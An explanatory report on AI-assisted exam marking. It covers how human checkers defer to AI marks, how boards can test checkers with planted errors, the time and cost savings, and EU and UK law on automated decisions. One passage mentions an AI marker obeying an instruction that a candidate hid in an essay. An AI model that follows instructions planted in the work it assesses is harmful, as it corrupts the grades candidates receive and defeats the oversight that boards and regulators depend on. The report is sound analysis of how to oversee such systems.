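Two registered experiments include the missing comparison group, teachers who see no AI mark. In *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, which was due to run from September to November 2025, teachers in American-style K–12 schools grade short pieces of work with no AI input, a suggested grade, or the same grade and a short explanation. *Teacher Biases and AI* compares teachers with no AI, an untrained AI and a trained one, and varies the pupil's name to test whether AI reduces or magnifies bias. Neither experiment appears to have any published results yet.

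### Reasons to be more optimistic

Some people who have worked with AI feedback think they kept control of it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) is a randomised trial of FeedbackWriter, a tool that suggests feedback to teaching assistants on a large university course. The assistants said that the AI's mistakes had little effect. They could easily change its suggestions, the tool adopted none of them by default, and they knew that it tended to be too strict. When the AI's suggestions differed from their own view, some went back to the work and reconsidered, and one thought this made for "a more thorough job".

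An AI can clearly prompt people to think. But the assistants were describing their own experience, and they couldn't report mistakes they hadn't noticed. They also said that the AI made their grading more consistent, which could be a benefit or a sign that they were deferring to it. If two examiners each move halfway towards the same AI mark, the gap between them halves even if the AI is wrong, so marks can become more reliable without becoming more valid.

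*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) found that schoolteachers around Puget Sound, in Washington State, did not treat AI output as final. They valued its written comments even when they doubted its scores. These teachers had volunteered for a small pilot and knew their pupils, whereas an examiner who checks hundreds of anonymous scripts has less information for judging whether the AI's mark is right.

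### When people and AI do worse together

Research on other tasks suggests that giving a person an AI's answer is often a poor way to combine human and AI judgement. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI alone was better than the person alone.

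Marking is a decision, so the warning applies to examiners who review AI marks. It applies much less when an examiner and an AI mark separately and disagreements go to someone else. The experiments also covered many kinds of task and used AI from 2023 or earlier, so a board can't use their average to predict how trained examiners would do with a mark scheme and today's models.

In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found a different fault. AI predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Suppose an examiner and an AI both give an essay 18 because of its vocabulary. The AI's mark adds very little information, but an examiner who treats it as a separate opinion will become more confident. A board therefore can't correct how examiners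 check marks just by telling them to trust the AI less, because they may already be overruling it in the wrong places.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person assisted by AI. For marking, this favours dividing the scripts between examiners and the AI, with examiners marking their share without seeing the AI's marks.

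Expertise does not guarantee good checking either. Digital Health Insights describes experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. Physicians treated the patients and saw the outcomes, which could have shown them that the classification was wrong, but they failed to recognise this and did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. Examiners would be worse off in one respect, since no later event shows what mark an essay should have received.

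### How good a checker has to be

Suppose the AI gives the wrong mark to 10% of scripts, and an examiner working alone would give the wrong mark to 8%. A checker catches some of the AI's errors but also spoils some sound marks, by changing a defensible mark to an indefensible one. If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the checker catches and *s* the share of sound marks that the checker spoils,

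share of marks left wrong = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Sound marks spoiled | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 80% | 2% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

The checker in the first row improves on the AI's marks but does worse than an examiner who never saw them. A board that compared the results only with the AI's original marks would think the checking was working. The checker would have to catch more than 38% of the AI's errors to do better than the examiner working without the AI.

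In the third row the AI is much better and the checker is as good as in the second, but checking now makes the marks slightly worse than the AI's own, because the AI makes so few errors that the checker spoils more marks than they correct. At that spoiling rate, the checker would have to catch 98% of the errors to break even. In the fourth row the checker avoids this problem by changing a mark only when it is clearly indefensible, as English reviewers are already supposed to do.

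More accurate AI may also make checkers less attentive. In a batch of 230 scripts, an AI that errs on 10% makes 23 mistakes. One that errs on 2% makes only about five, so a checker could easily go for days without seeing a mistake.

### Marking before seeing the AI's mark

Examiners who mark a script before seeing the AI's mark, as New Zealand's do on the scripts its AI sends them, can't be influenced by that mark while they read, but they can be once it appears. If the software lets an examiner change a 17 to a 15 after seeing the AI's 12, most of the benefit of marking first is lost. The board should lock the examiner's first mark and send any script with a large gap between the two marks to another person. The Cambridge-led team behind the psychology-essay study recommends something similar, with AI as a "second pair of eyes" that could flag large discrepancies for a person to review (University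 of Cambridge, 2026).

The AI also needs to mark without seeing the examiner's mark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested eight language models, and seven gave lower scores when the prompt contained information about an earlier score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted the most, by about 0.7 points. The prompt contained more than the earlier score, so the score alone may not explain the whole shift, and newer models may behave differently. But a board can easily leave the examiner's mark out of the prompt.

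### Hiding only the number

A board might show examiners the AI's comments but not its mark, hoping the comments will be useful on their own. No experiment seems to have tested whether this works in marking, and comments can easily reveal the mark. In a levels-based scheme, for example, the phrase "limited explanation" may come straight from the description of level two.

The AI could reveal less by highlighting the passages that deal with each criterion without rating them, leaving the examiner to judge their quality. FeedbackWriter's assistants used its highlights to understand the AI's reasoning and double-check their own. Highlights can still mislead, because an examiner may skim the passages the AI hasn't highlighted, and those could include an unusual argument.

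### Planting errors

English exam boards already put seed scripts, which senior examiners have marked in advance, into examiners' queues. To test whether checkers use their own judgement, a board could attach a wrong AI mark to a seed script and see whether the checker corrects it. Airports test security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

A board could identify a poor checker with only a few planted errors. If it planted 20, a checker who catches 80% of errors would usually correct between 13 and 19 of them, and one who catches 30% would usually correct between 2 and 10. Twenty scripts is about 9% of the average load in England. The board would also have to plant scripts with sound AI marks, because otherwise a checker who changed every mark would get a perfect score.

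No experiment appears to have tested whether planting errors makes examiners better at checking AI marks. Planted errors are still a good way to measure how well examiners check, provided they resemble real ones. A zero for a good essay is easy to spot, but it is harder to notice that a strong essay has been given three marks too few, or that the AI followed an instruction the candidate hid in the text.

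Telling checkers about the AI's errors may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's classifications, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants. But this wasn't a marking task, and people who said they noticed errors may not have corrected them. A board could give a more useful warning by showing each checker the planted errors they had missed.

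### Reasons for agreeing

Checking software might require a reason only when someone changes a mark, which would make it easier to agree with the AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checking AI suggestions in a data-labelling task corrected fewer of them when they had to supply the right value themselves.

Asking checkers for a reason every time would remove this imbalance, but I know of no trial of this in marking. They might write "meets level three" hundreds of times, or paraphrase the AI's comments. It would be better to ask for something they could give only after reading the essay, such as the sentence that best supports the mark and the strongest case for a higher mark.

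*Bias in the Loop* suggests another solution, which is to have one group judge whether the AI's suggestions are right and another correct the ones the first group rejects. In an examination, the first examiner would say only whether the AI's mark was defensible. If it wasn't, a second examiner would mark a clean copy without knowing the AI's mark. Rejecting a mark would then take the first examiner no longer than approving it. But the first examiner would still see the AI's marks and might accept too many wrong ones.

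### Time and the freedom to disagree

A limit on how much each person checks is reasonable, but there is little evidence about where to set it. The research on whether ordinary markers get worse through a batch is mixed, and checking may be more monotonous than marking. A limit on speed is easier to justify. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word essay takes five minutes to read, so anyone who approves 30 such essays in an hour can't have read them all. A slower pace doesn't prove that someone read every essay, since people can leave an essay open while they do something else.

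Letting checkers overrule the AI freely is also hard to argue against, but it is untested as a separate remedy. Assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial mentioned how easily they could change the AI's suggestions, but the trial didn't compare them with assistants who found it difficult. A board could also discourage disagreement unintentionally. If it rates checkers by how often they agree with the AI, or asks them to justify every change to a supervisor, most will learn to approve the AI's marks.

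Checkers still need to be told when they have changed a sound AI mark to a worse one. The fair standard for judging their decisions is the senior examiners' mark, and a checker should face the same consequences for wrongly accepting an AI mark as for wrongly changing one.

### What an examination body should measure

Software makes it easy to count how often people change AI output. *AICoFe* (2026) describes a feedback system whose dashboard records how much teachers alter the AI's text. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (2026) uses logs from another platform, on which 117 teachers accepted, edited or rewrote 1,349 AI drafts. Such records can identify a teacher who accepts everything, but they don't show whether teachers used their own judgement, because a teacher might accept a draft after careful thought or change its commas without considering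 whether it is right.

The proportion of changed marks can be just as misleading. The weak checker in the first row of the table changes 4.8% of marks, and three-fifths of those changes are correct. Suppose another checker works with an AI that is wrong on 4% of scripts, corrects 80% of its errors and wrongly changes 2% of the correct marks. That checker changes 5.1% of marks, almost the same proportion, but leaves only 2.7% of marks wrong, compared with 8.8% for the weak checker.

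The board should therefore measure the share of planted errors that checkers catch and the share of correct marks that they make wrong. It should report harsh and generous errors separately, and look closely at scripts near the grade boundaries. It also needs a random sample of scripts that some examiners mark with the AI's mark visible and others mark without it. Using a senior panel's marks as the benchmark, it could then compare checked marks with those given by the AI alone and by examiners alone.

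A small experiment can measure anchoring even when nobody knows the right mark. Using scripts from an earlier year, the board could show one group of examiners an AI mark raised by two and another group the same mark lowered by two. Then

pull = (average final mark in the first group − average in the second) ÷ 4

If the averages are 16.6 and 15.4, the pull is 0.3, meaning that the AI's mark moves examiners 30% of the way towards it on average. With 200 checks in each group, and examiners' marks for the same essay typically varying by three, the standard error would be about 0.08. If the pull were close to 1, examiners would be approving the AI's marks while using almost none of their own judgement.

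Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that organisations should produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system. He surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. Worse, the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable and shift the blame to the person who is supposed to supervise it. Many of the decisions he discusses, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, are hard to test because nobody can agree on the right answer beforehand. Examination boards can run such tests more easily because they already have scripts with agreed marks and staff who know how to use them.

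If most checkers fail the test, the board should change the arrangement instead of retraining them individually, most obviously by having them mark without seeing the AI's mark. If they pass, the result holds only for the model they were checking. The assistants using FeedbackWriter coped with its mistakes partly because they knew it was too strict, and an update could make it too generous. A board that changes its model would also have to retest its checkers.

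## How much time and money is saved when people stay involved

Checking AI marks takes time, and so does testing the people who check them. An exam board that uses AI to save money needs to know how much it still saves after accounting for this work. Only a few studies have timed AI-assisted marking with examiners involved, and their results range from a very large saving to none.

### Timing the markers

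The most careful timings come from two undergraduate mathematics courses in Brussels. In *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 marked six short handwritten tests. It marked each answer five times, and the highest score became the provisional one. A person then looked at the answer, the scores and the model's reasoning, and accepted or changed the provisional score.

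Six graders marked sets of 30 answers both with and without the AI, and the researchers varied which came first. The graders took 23.3% less time on average with the AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 40.5%, so the true saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-fifths. The paper's introduction gives the saving as 16% and doesn't explain the difference. The saving varied widely by question, averaging about 37% on three of the six questions and only about 6% on the other three.

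The graders agreed with the AI about as well as two people marking by hand agreed with each other, but they had seen the AI's score, so anchoring may explain some of the agreement. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues see signs of this. In about 3% of comparisons, the grader and the AI were further apart than two human graders ever were. This suggests the graders did overrule the AI's worst mistakes, though the researchers didn't plant errors to measure how many the graders missed. The researchers also tried to detect bad marks from the spread of the five scores but found no reliable threshold, so a person had to check every answer.

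The timings cover only the grading. Someone also had to write a worked solution and a detailed marking key for each question, and refine the key repeatedly because the model followed it so literally. If an answer takes a minute to mark by hand, a 23% saving is 14 seconds. At that rate, markers would have to grade more than 500 answers to recover two extra hours spent on the key.

A study of trainee teachers reports a much bigger saving on work with higher stakes. Final-year trainees in Australia must submit a portfolio of lesson plans, pupils' work and reflections to show that they are ready to teach. Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, asked six assessors to mark one portfolio unaided and then another with a tool built on GPT-4, which picked out evidence and drafted feedback. The average marking time fell by 82%, from 78.8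 minutes to about 13. The assessors' ratings of time pressure fell from 70 to 20 out of 100, and of mental demand from 90 to 45. Their feedback also became more consistent, covering an average of 6.8 of the seven teaching standards instead of 5.3.

This design can't show how much of the change the AI caused, because all six assessors used the AI second and on a different portfolio, and the times with AI are approximate. Ersozlu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim a causal effect. They also didn't test whether the marks were right. The assessors attributed the saving to less writing, not less scrutiny, but without AI they had written only about 250 words of feedback each, which is unlikely to take 65 minutes. They normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio, so an assessor who finishes one in 13 minutes has probably relied on the tool for some of the reading, even though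 the instructions were to form a judgement before looking at its output.

A randomised experiment in a university machine-learning course found no saving. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues, 2026), 11 teaching assistants marked answers in the ordinary way, then saw an AI draft of the feedback for a random half. The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points, but the teaching assistants spent 10.6 seconds longer per answer at this stage, or about four extra hours over the 1,410 answers with drafts. Because the AI came in after the marking, the experiment can't show whether it would have made the marking itself faster. On 3.9% of the answers, the draft also made the teaching assistant think the mark should be lower. Times Higher Education reported that Jisc's pilot also left it doubtful whether academics would save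 time in the long run.

Some published time savings are calculated rather than measured. *Edhivo* (2026), a paper about a marking platform, gets a 50% saving by assuming that a person takes 5 minutes to mark a student's answers and 2.5 minutes to check the AI's marks. *Pensieve Grader* (2025) reports savings of 40% to 80%, using a formula that includes no human time, even for checking, for answers the AI marks correctly with high confidence.

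The examinations with the heaviest marking could save the most, but they may not have the records to measure the saving. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports that about 20 people take two and a half days to mark some 350 olympiad submissions, often working more than 12 hours a day. The researchers had no logs of the graders' time to compare with the AI's.

### From class tests to examinations

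The six Brussels tests together were worth at most one point on a final grade out of 20. With so little at stake, a grader can reasonably approve a score after a quick look. An examiner whose decision could deny someone a licence should read more slowly, and a board would add seeds, audits and second opinions. Taking the highest of five AI scores is a generous rule for a bonus test, but in a competition for university places it would favour candidates whose scores happened to vary most.

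The time saved also depends on the type of answer. The Brussels marking keys broke each solution into small steps worth two or three points, which a grader can check one by one. A history essay has no such steps. *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with quizzes and homework. For high-stakes examinations, it suggests accepting the AI's mark where the AI gives full credit and leaving most partly correct answers to people. That could save a lot of time on a simple chemistry question, but hardly anyone gets full marks on a 25-mark history question, so examiners would still have to mark nearly every essay.

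### The cost of a script

Suppose an examiner takes 10 minutes to mark a script by hand. With AI, the examiner instead reviews the AI's mark in 6 minutes and re-marks 30% of the scripts, which takes a further 8 minutes each. Preparing the prompt, the mark scheme and the software takes 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes. Then

minutes per script = review time + (share re-marked × time to re-mark) + (set-up time ÷ number of scripts)

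| Scripts | Review | Re-marking | Set-up | Total minutes per script | Compared with marking by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 12.4 | 12 hours lost |
| 750 | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 10.0 | No difference |
| 3,000 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 8.8 | 60 hours saved |
| 30,000 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 8.4 | 780 hours saved |

These figures are invented, but the formula shows what the saving depends on. Marking more scripts reduces the set-up time per script, but the saving here can never exceed 1.6 minutes a script, or 16%, because someone still reviews every one. If examiners re-marked half the scripts instead of 30%, there would be no saving, however many scripts there were. The board can't cut the six-minute review much either, since it leaves only about one minute to judge a 1,200-word essay after reading it.

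Routing saves far more. If examiners mark a quarter of 3,000 scripts by hand and nobody looks at the rest, the work takes an average of 2.9 minutes per script (2.5 + 0.4). All of the saving comes from the scripts that nobody reads, which is also how Texas managed with about two-thirds fewer scorers.

*Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI-run oral examination for 247 students. No member of staff was in the room, and nobody reviewed a grade before the system recorded it. Running the examination took a teaching assistant about 40 hours over the semester, plus two to three hours per exercise to review the topics. A human examiner would have needed an estimated 146 hours for the examining alone.

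The AI costs very little. *Edhivo* puts the price of marking a ten-question test at under a third of a cent per student, and the oral examination cost at most $1.37 per sitting on average. Almost all the money goes on people. If the senior examiners who do the set-up cost twice as much per hour as the ordinary examiners, the break-even point in the example rises from 750 scripts to 1,500.

### New questions need new human marks

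The 20 hours of set-up don't include checking whether the AI marks the question accurately. Schneider, Richner and Riser (2022), in *Towards Trustworthy AutoGrading of Short, Multi-lingual, Multi-type Answers*, trained models on about 10 million question–answer pairs and still concluded that teachers should check the AI on every examination. Good average accuracy on past questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on the next one, which may use new terms or a teacher's unusual phrasing. They call this manual work "a major hurdle" that greatly reduces the benefit of automatic marking.

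To limit that work, Schneider and colleagues use the difficult answers that the AI already passes to the teacher. If the AI would have marked those unusually badly, the teacher should distrust its marks on the easy ones too. On a small examination, this reliably detects only large faults. With models much weaker than today's, they could leave only about 10% of answers to the AI if they were to reach about 98% accuracy without wrongly failing any correct answer. Better models have made that figure out of date, but their marks still need checking. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026), which uses the AI's confidence to decide who marks each short answer, found that the best adjustment to the confidence scores differed between datasets and needed updating as the data changed.

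This takes a lot of examiner time for English examinations, because boards reuse or pre-test so few of their questions. Suppose a board expects the AI to get about 5% of marks wrong and wants to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. It needs about 460 randomly chosen scripts. If two examiners mark each one without seeing the AI's mark, that takes 20 minutes a script. Even if those marks also count as the candidates' results, so nobody has to review the scripts again, the average time per script for 3,000 scripts rises from 8.8 minutes to 10.6, and the board would do better to mark by hand. With 30,000 scripts the average is 8.6 minutes, and the board keeps most of the saving.

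AI marking is therefore easier to justify in GCSE English than in an A level with a few thousand candidates. A test that used the same question for 3,000 candidates in each of ten sessions could also spread the cost over 30,000 scripts, provided the model stayed the same. Williamson makes this point about English-language tests, which repeatedly assess the same skills in similar candidates. She also suggests that consistent results on one type of question could support using the AI on a similar new one, if experts can explain why it should mark that question well too. A board might then need a smaller sample.

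### Costs that the timings leave out

Timing studies usually stop when the grader enters the last mark, so they leave out the time the board then spends on appeals. In *Explain Your Code*, students appealed against 23 of 461 results. One recurring error caused 13 of those appeals, and the correction had to cover every affected student, including those who hadn't appealed. If AI marking raised the share of scripts that candidates challenge by five percentage points, and each challenge took 20 minutes, it would add an average of one minute per script. That is most of the 1.2 minutes saved per script in the 3,000-script example.

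The loss of marking skill would take longer to appear. Many examiners are practising teachers who mark for a few weeks a year and use what they learn in their classrooms. Marking hundreds of answers from other schools shows them what a mark scheme rewards and which mistakes are common. If the number of examiners fell sharply, schools as well as boards would lose some expertise. Boards or the government could offer training instead, but Williamson warns that it might not last, because schools might give it a lower priority than paid marking and the funding could end once the initial enthusiasm faded.

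A board also needs enough examiners to take over if the AI fails. Suppose it used to employ 1,000 examiners, who marked 230 scripts each, and now employs 300. If it finds a serious fault and has to mark everything by hand, each examiner gets about 767 scripts. At 10 minutes a script, that is 128 hours of marking instead of 38, in the few weeks before results. The board could not quickly recruit replacements, since they would need standardisation first and some would not have marked for years.

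As a precaution, the board could keep the other 700 examiners and give each of them 50 scripts a year to mark without AI, which comes to 35,000 scripts, or about 15% of the total. This would use up a good part of the saving, but the board needs fresh human marks to test the AI anyway and could use these. Fifty scripts a year may not be enough to keep an examiner's judgement sharp, but it is much better than none.

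Teachers who stopped marking their own students' work would also lose a chance to spot problems. Schneider and colleagues point out that a teacher may notice cheating while marking, or signs of distress in an essay. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* called taking time over marking "part of our obligation to students". This objection is strong for coursework and class tests but weak for public examinations, where scripts are anonymous.

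### Where the freed time goes

Supporters of AI marking can reply that teachers have better things to do with the time, such as teaching or examining students orally. Nobody seems to have shown that teachers use the time this way when AI takes over the marking of a high-stakes examination, but there is some evidence from schools.

J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil* describes the best evidence, a randomised trial in 178 Brazilian schools with about 19,000 students. An AI system scored and commented on students' practice essays for the national university entrance examination. These students discussed about 35% more essays individually with their teachers than students in the comparison schools did, and their essay scores rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Adding human graders to the AI didn't raise scores further.

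That is a real benefit, but it doesn't prove that saved marking time became teaching time, because the students also wrote about 30% more practice essays, so there was more to discuss. Teachers who had only the AI system did not report having more time. The share of teachers who felt very short of time fell from 23% to 9%, but only where human graders had taken over part of the marking.

Teachers who save time on one task can easily end up spending it on another. In a survey of 1,033 UK teachers, reported in Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*, 51% of those who used AI said it had eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours. Examination marking presents a further difficulty because teachers do it for a board as paid seasonal work. If AI replaces them, they gain free evenings but lose the income, and their pupils don't automatically get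 more teaching. Williamson sees more promise in coursework and performances, which teachers already mark as part of their jobs.

Oral examinations would take far more time than AI-assisted marking is likely to save. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) reports oral examinations averaging 22 minutes, so a single human examiner would have needed about 13 hours for 36 students. The 60 hours saved on 3,000 scripts in the earlier example would be enough for about 164 oral examinations of that length, or half as many with two examiners. A board could use them for a few doubtful cases, but not for every candidate.

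## Who answers for a mark: law, appeals and candidates' trust

A board that wants to keep most of the saving from AI marking may ask its examiners to approve the AI's marks quickly. An examiner who approves 200 an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to read about 72 words at 240 words a minute. The examiner could check a one-sentence biology answer properly, but could read only the opening of our candidate's history essay. Whether the law counts such an approval as a human decision depends on the country and on what the examiner had a real chance to judge.

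### The EU's rule on automated decisions

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A grade that settles a university place would almost certainly qualify. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, and it must provide safeguards, such as the right to have a person step in and the right to contest the result. According to a recital, one of the explanatory notes that guide how courts read the regulation, these decisions should not concern a child, which is awkward for school examinations because many candidates are children.

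The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder to get round the rule by having a person approve every mark. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weightings secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because lenders generally don't have the information.

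An AI's mark could have the same role as the credit score. Suppose a supplier's AI marks the essays and the board's examiners leave 99% of the marks unchanged. The AI may simply be accurate, but if the examiners spend only 18 seconds on each essay, they can't say they checked its marks. A court might still treat the case differently from the credit score if the board ran its own AI, because the board would then hold all the information and could explain the mark.

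Colonna (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education (AIED)*, reports that courts and data-protection authorities expect reviewers to be able to override the system and not simply approve its output. They also expect organisations to train these reviewers.

### Britain's replacement

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

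Under the amended British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The organisation must then tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. These limits could matter in an English language examination, where a candidate might write about their own illness. It is unclear whether an AI's mark for the quality of that writing would count as a decision based on health data.

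The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what makes human involvement in a decision meaningful. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person should review the decision while it can still change, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. They should do this for every decision rather than spot-check, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The draft lists "awarding grades" among the things that may significantly affect someone.

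Even if our fast examiner is well trained and free to change any mark, they cannot take an essay into account without reading it, so the board would probably have to treat those essay marks as automated decisions. That would not make the marks unlawful under British data-protection law, but it would give candidates the extra rights. Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker is a separate obstacle.

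Calling the AI a marking assistant would not show that a person was meaningfully involved in the marking. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved.

It is less clear whether the decision is the mark for each answer or the candidate's overall grade, and Ofqual's rule has the same ambiguity. If it is the grade, a board would have a weak argument that senior examiners take part in every decision by setting the grade boundaries. They set the same boundaries for everyone without looking at most candidates' work, and the ICO does not accept designing a system as involvement in its individual decisions.

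These details could change. The guidance was still a draft in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), and the ICO must also produce a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations that define meaningful involvement in particular cases.

### The EU AI Act

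The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, not by who takes the final decision. Marking falls under the entry for AI "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", which is high-risk (quoted in Limante, 2026, *AI in Education*). High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier cannot avoid the category just by requiring a person to approve the output. A marking system is therefore high-risk regardless of how many marks an hour the examiner approves.

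In the European Commission's draft examples for education, a system that proposes examination grades is high-risk if they count towards a final evaluation. A tool that looks for unusual patterns in instructors' past grading, and leaves a person to investigate them, is exempt. An AI that finds harsh examiners from their average marks would probably be exempt too. But AI checking usually gives every script a comparison mark, which means evaluating each candidate's work, and the examples don't make clear whether that is exempt.

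| Arrangement | Solely automated under data-protection law? | High-risk under the draft AI Act guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Examiner approves 200 one-sentence answers an hour | Probably not, if they read each one | Yes |
| Examiner approves 200 essays an hour | Probably | Yes |
| Routing, for scripts that no examiner sees | Yes, if the mark counts as the decision | Yes |
| Examiner marks; AI looks for harsh or erratic examiners | No | Probably exempt |
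| Examiner marks; AI gives each script a comparison mark | No | Unclear |

The assessment industry wants fewer uses of AI to be classed as high risk. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* asks the Commission to keep its guidance proportionate and to draw on evidence from organisations that already run digital assessments. This is reasonable for AI that checks examiners' marking, since it would be odd to discourage boards from looking for mistakes, but it is a poor argument for exempting AI that proposes the marks.

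The examiner's speed matters to the Act's oversight duties. As Colonna explains, Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it explicitly mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the supplier's instructions, including those on oversight. If the instructions told examiners to read each essay and the board set a target of 200 an hour, the board would struggle to show that it had complied.

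Colonna also describes a ban on using AI in education to infer people's emotions from their faces, voices or body language, with limited medical and safety exceptions. A medical school in the EU that wanted AI to score students' empathy from video would need to check whether the ban covered this use.

The duties for high-risk systems in education were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

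### Challenging an AI's mark

Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that AI marking would complicate appeals. In the transcript of the hearing, the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026), he calls it a principle of natural justice that a candidate can ask "a different human being" to look at their work. He then asks what would happen if a reviewer thought the AI had got a mark wrong, since the same algorithms would have marked all the other candidates. Their marks might be wrong too, even if they hadn't asked for a review.

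A flaw in an AI marker can affect more scripts than the same flaw in one examiner, which makes it harder to correct. Suppose an AI undervalues unusual arguments in 300 of 30,000 history essays, and 15 of the affected candidates ask for a review. Reviewers correct those 15 marks, but the other 285 remain wrong, and the board has no simple way to find them. Re-marking all 30,000 essays at 10 minutes each would take 5,000 hours. If one examiner had the same weakness, the board could re-mark that examiner's 230 scripts in about 38 hours.

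One advantage of AI marking is that the board can run altered copies of an essay through the AI to find out what caused an error, provided it has kept the exact model and prompt. It can't do that with an examiner, who may not remember the script. With some faults, the affected scripts are also easy to find. If the AI missed the last page wherever the scan was faint, the board could find the faint scans and re-mark only those.

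A fault might also have made marks too high. Reviews in England can lower a mark, but only after a school has chosen to take that risk. If one candidate's review reveals a fault that raised marks, the board has to decide whether to lower the marks of other candidates who never asked for a review and may already have accepted university places. It would be better to decide how to handle such cases before the examination than in late August.

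AI marking also weakens the case for England's rule that reviewers must leave a defensible mark alone. If an AI gave our essay 14 and the reviewer would give it 16, there is no first examiner's opinion to protect. The board could instead have the reviewer mark a clean copy and use that mark. But candidates who asked for a review would then get a second chance that others didn't, which is the unfairness the 2016 rules were meant to reduce. Running the same AI again could not replace a reviewer, because models usually give the same mark again.

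Offering a human review doesn't turn the original mark into a human decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention, which is a safeguard afterwards. In an example from the ICO's draft, a bank's algorithm sets credit limits and staff look at a case only if the customer complains. The credit limit is still an automated decision. A board that relied on AI marks might also have to change its process for requesting reviews, because the right to contest an automated decision belongs to the candidate, whereas in England the school usually makes the request.

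### Academic judgement in universities

British universities mark their own students' work, and those in England and Wales have special protection from outside review. Their students can take complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but the Higher Education Act 2004 excludes complaints so far as they relate to "matters of academic judgment". *Academic judgement?* (Dickinson, 2025) explains that the courts take a similar approach. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the court grouped the question of what mark a student deserves with religious and aesthetic questions, which judges are badly placed to answer.

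The OIA can't review academic judgement, which it defines as judgement on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, so a student can't complain to it that an essay deserved 68 instead of 62. It can examine the facts of a case, the fairness of the procedure and any evidence of bias, so it could consider a complaint that the university lost two pages of the essay.

In Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (October 2026), Dickinson argues that universities could lose their protection against students disputing an expert's opinion of their work if they let AI mark. He thinks this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed an opinion. A student can't dispute the opinion but can dispute whether anyone formed one, because "who, or what, decided this mark?" is a question of fact. He doubts that having an academic approve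 the AI's mark would solve the problem, since the university saves time only if the academic doesn't redo the thinking.

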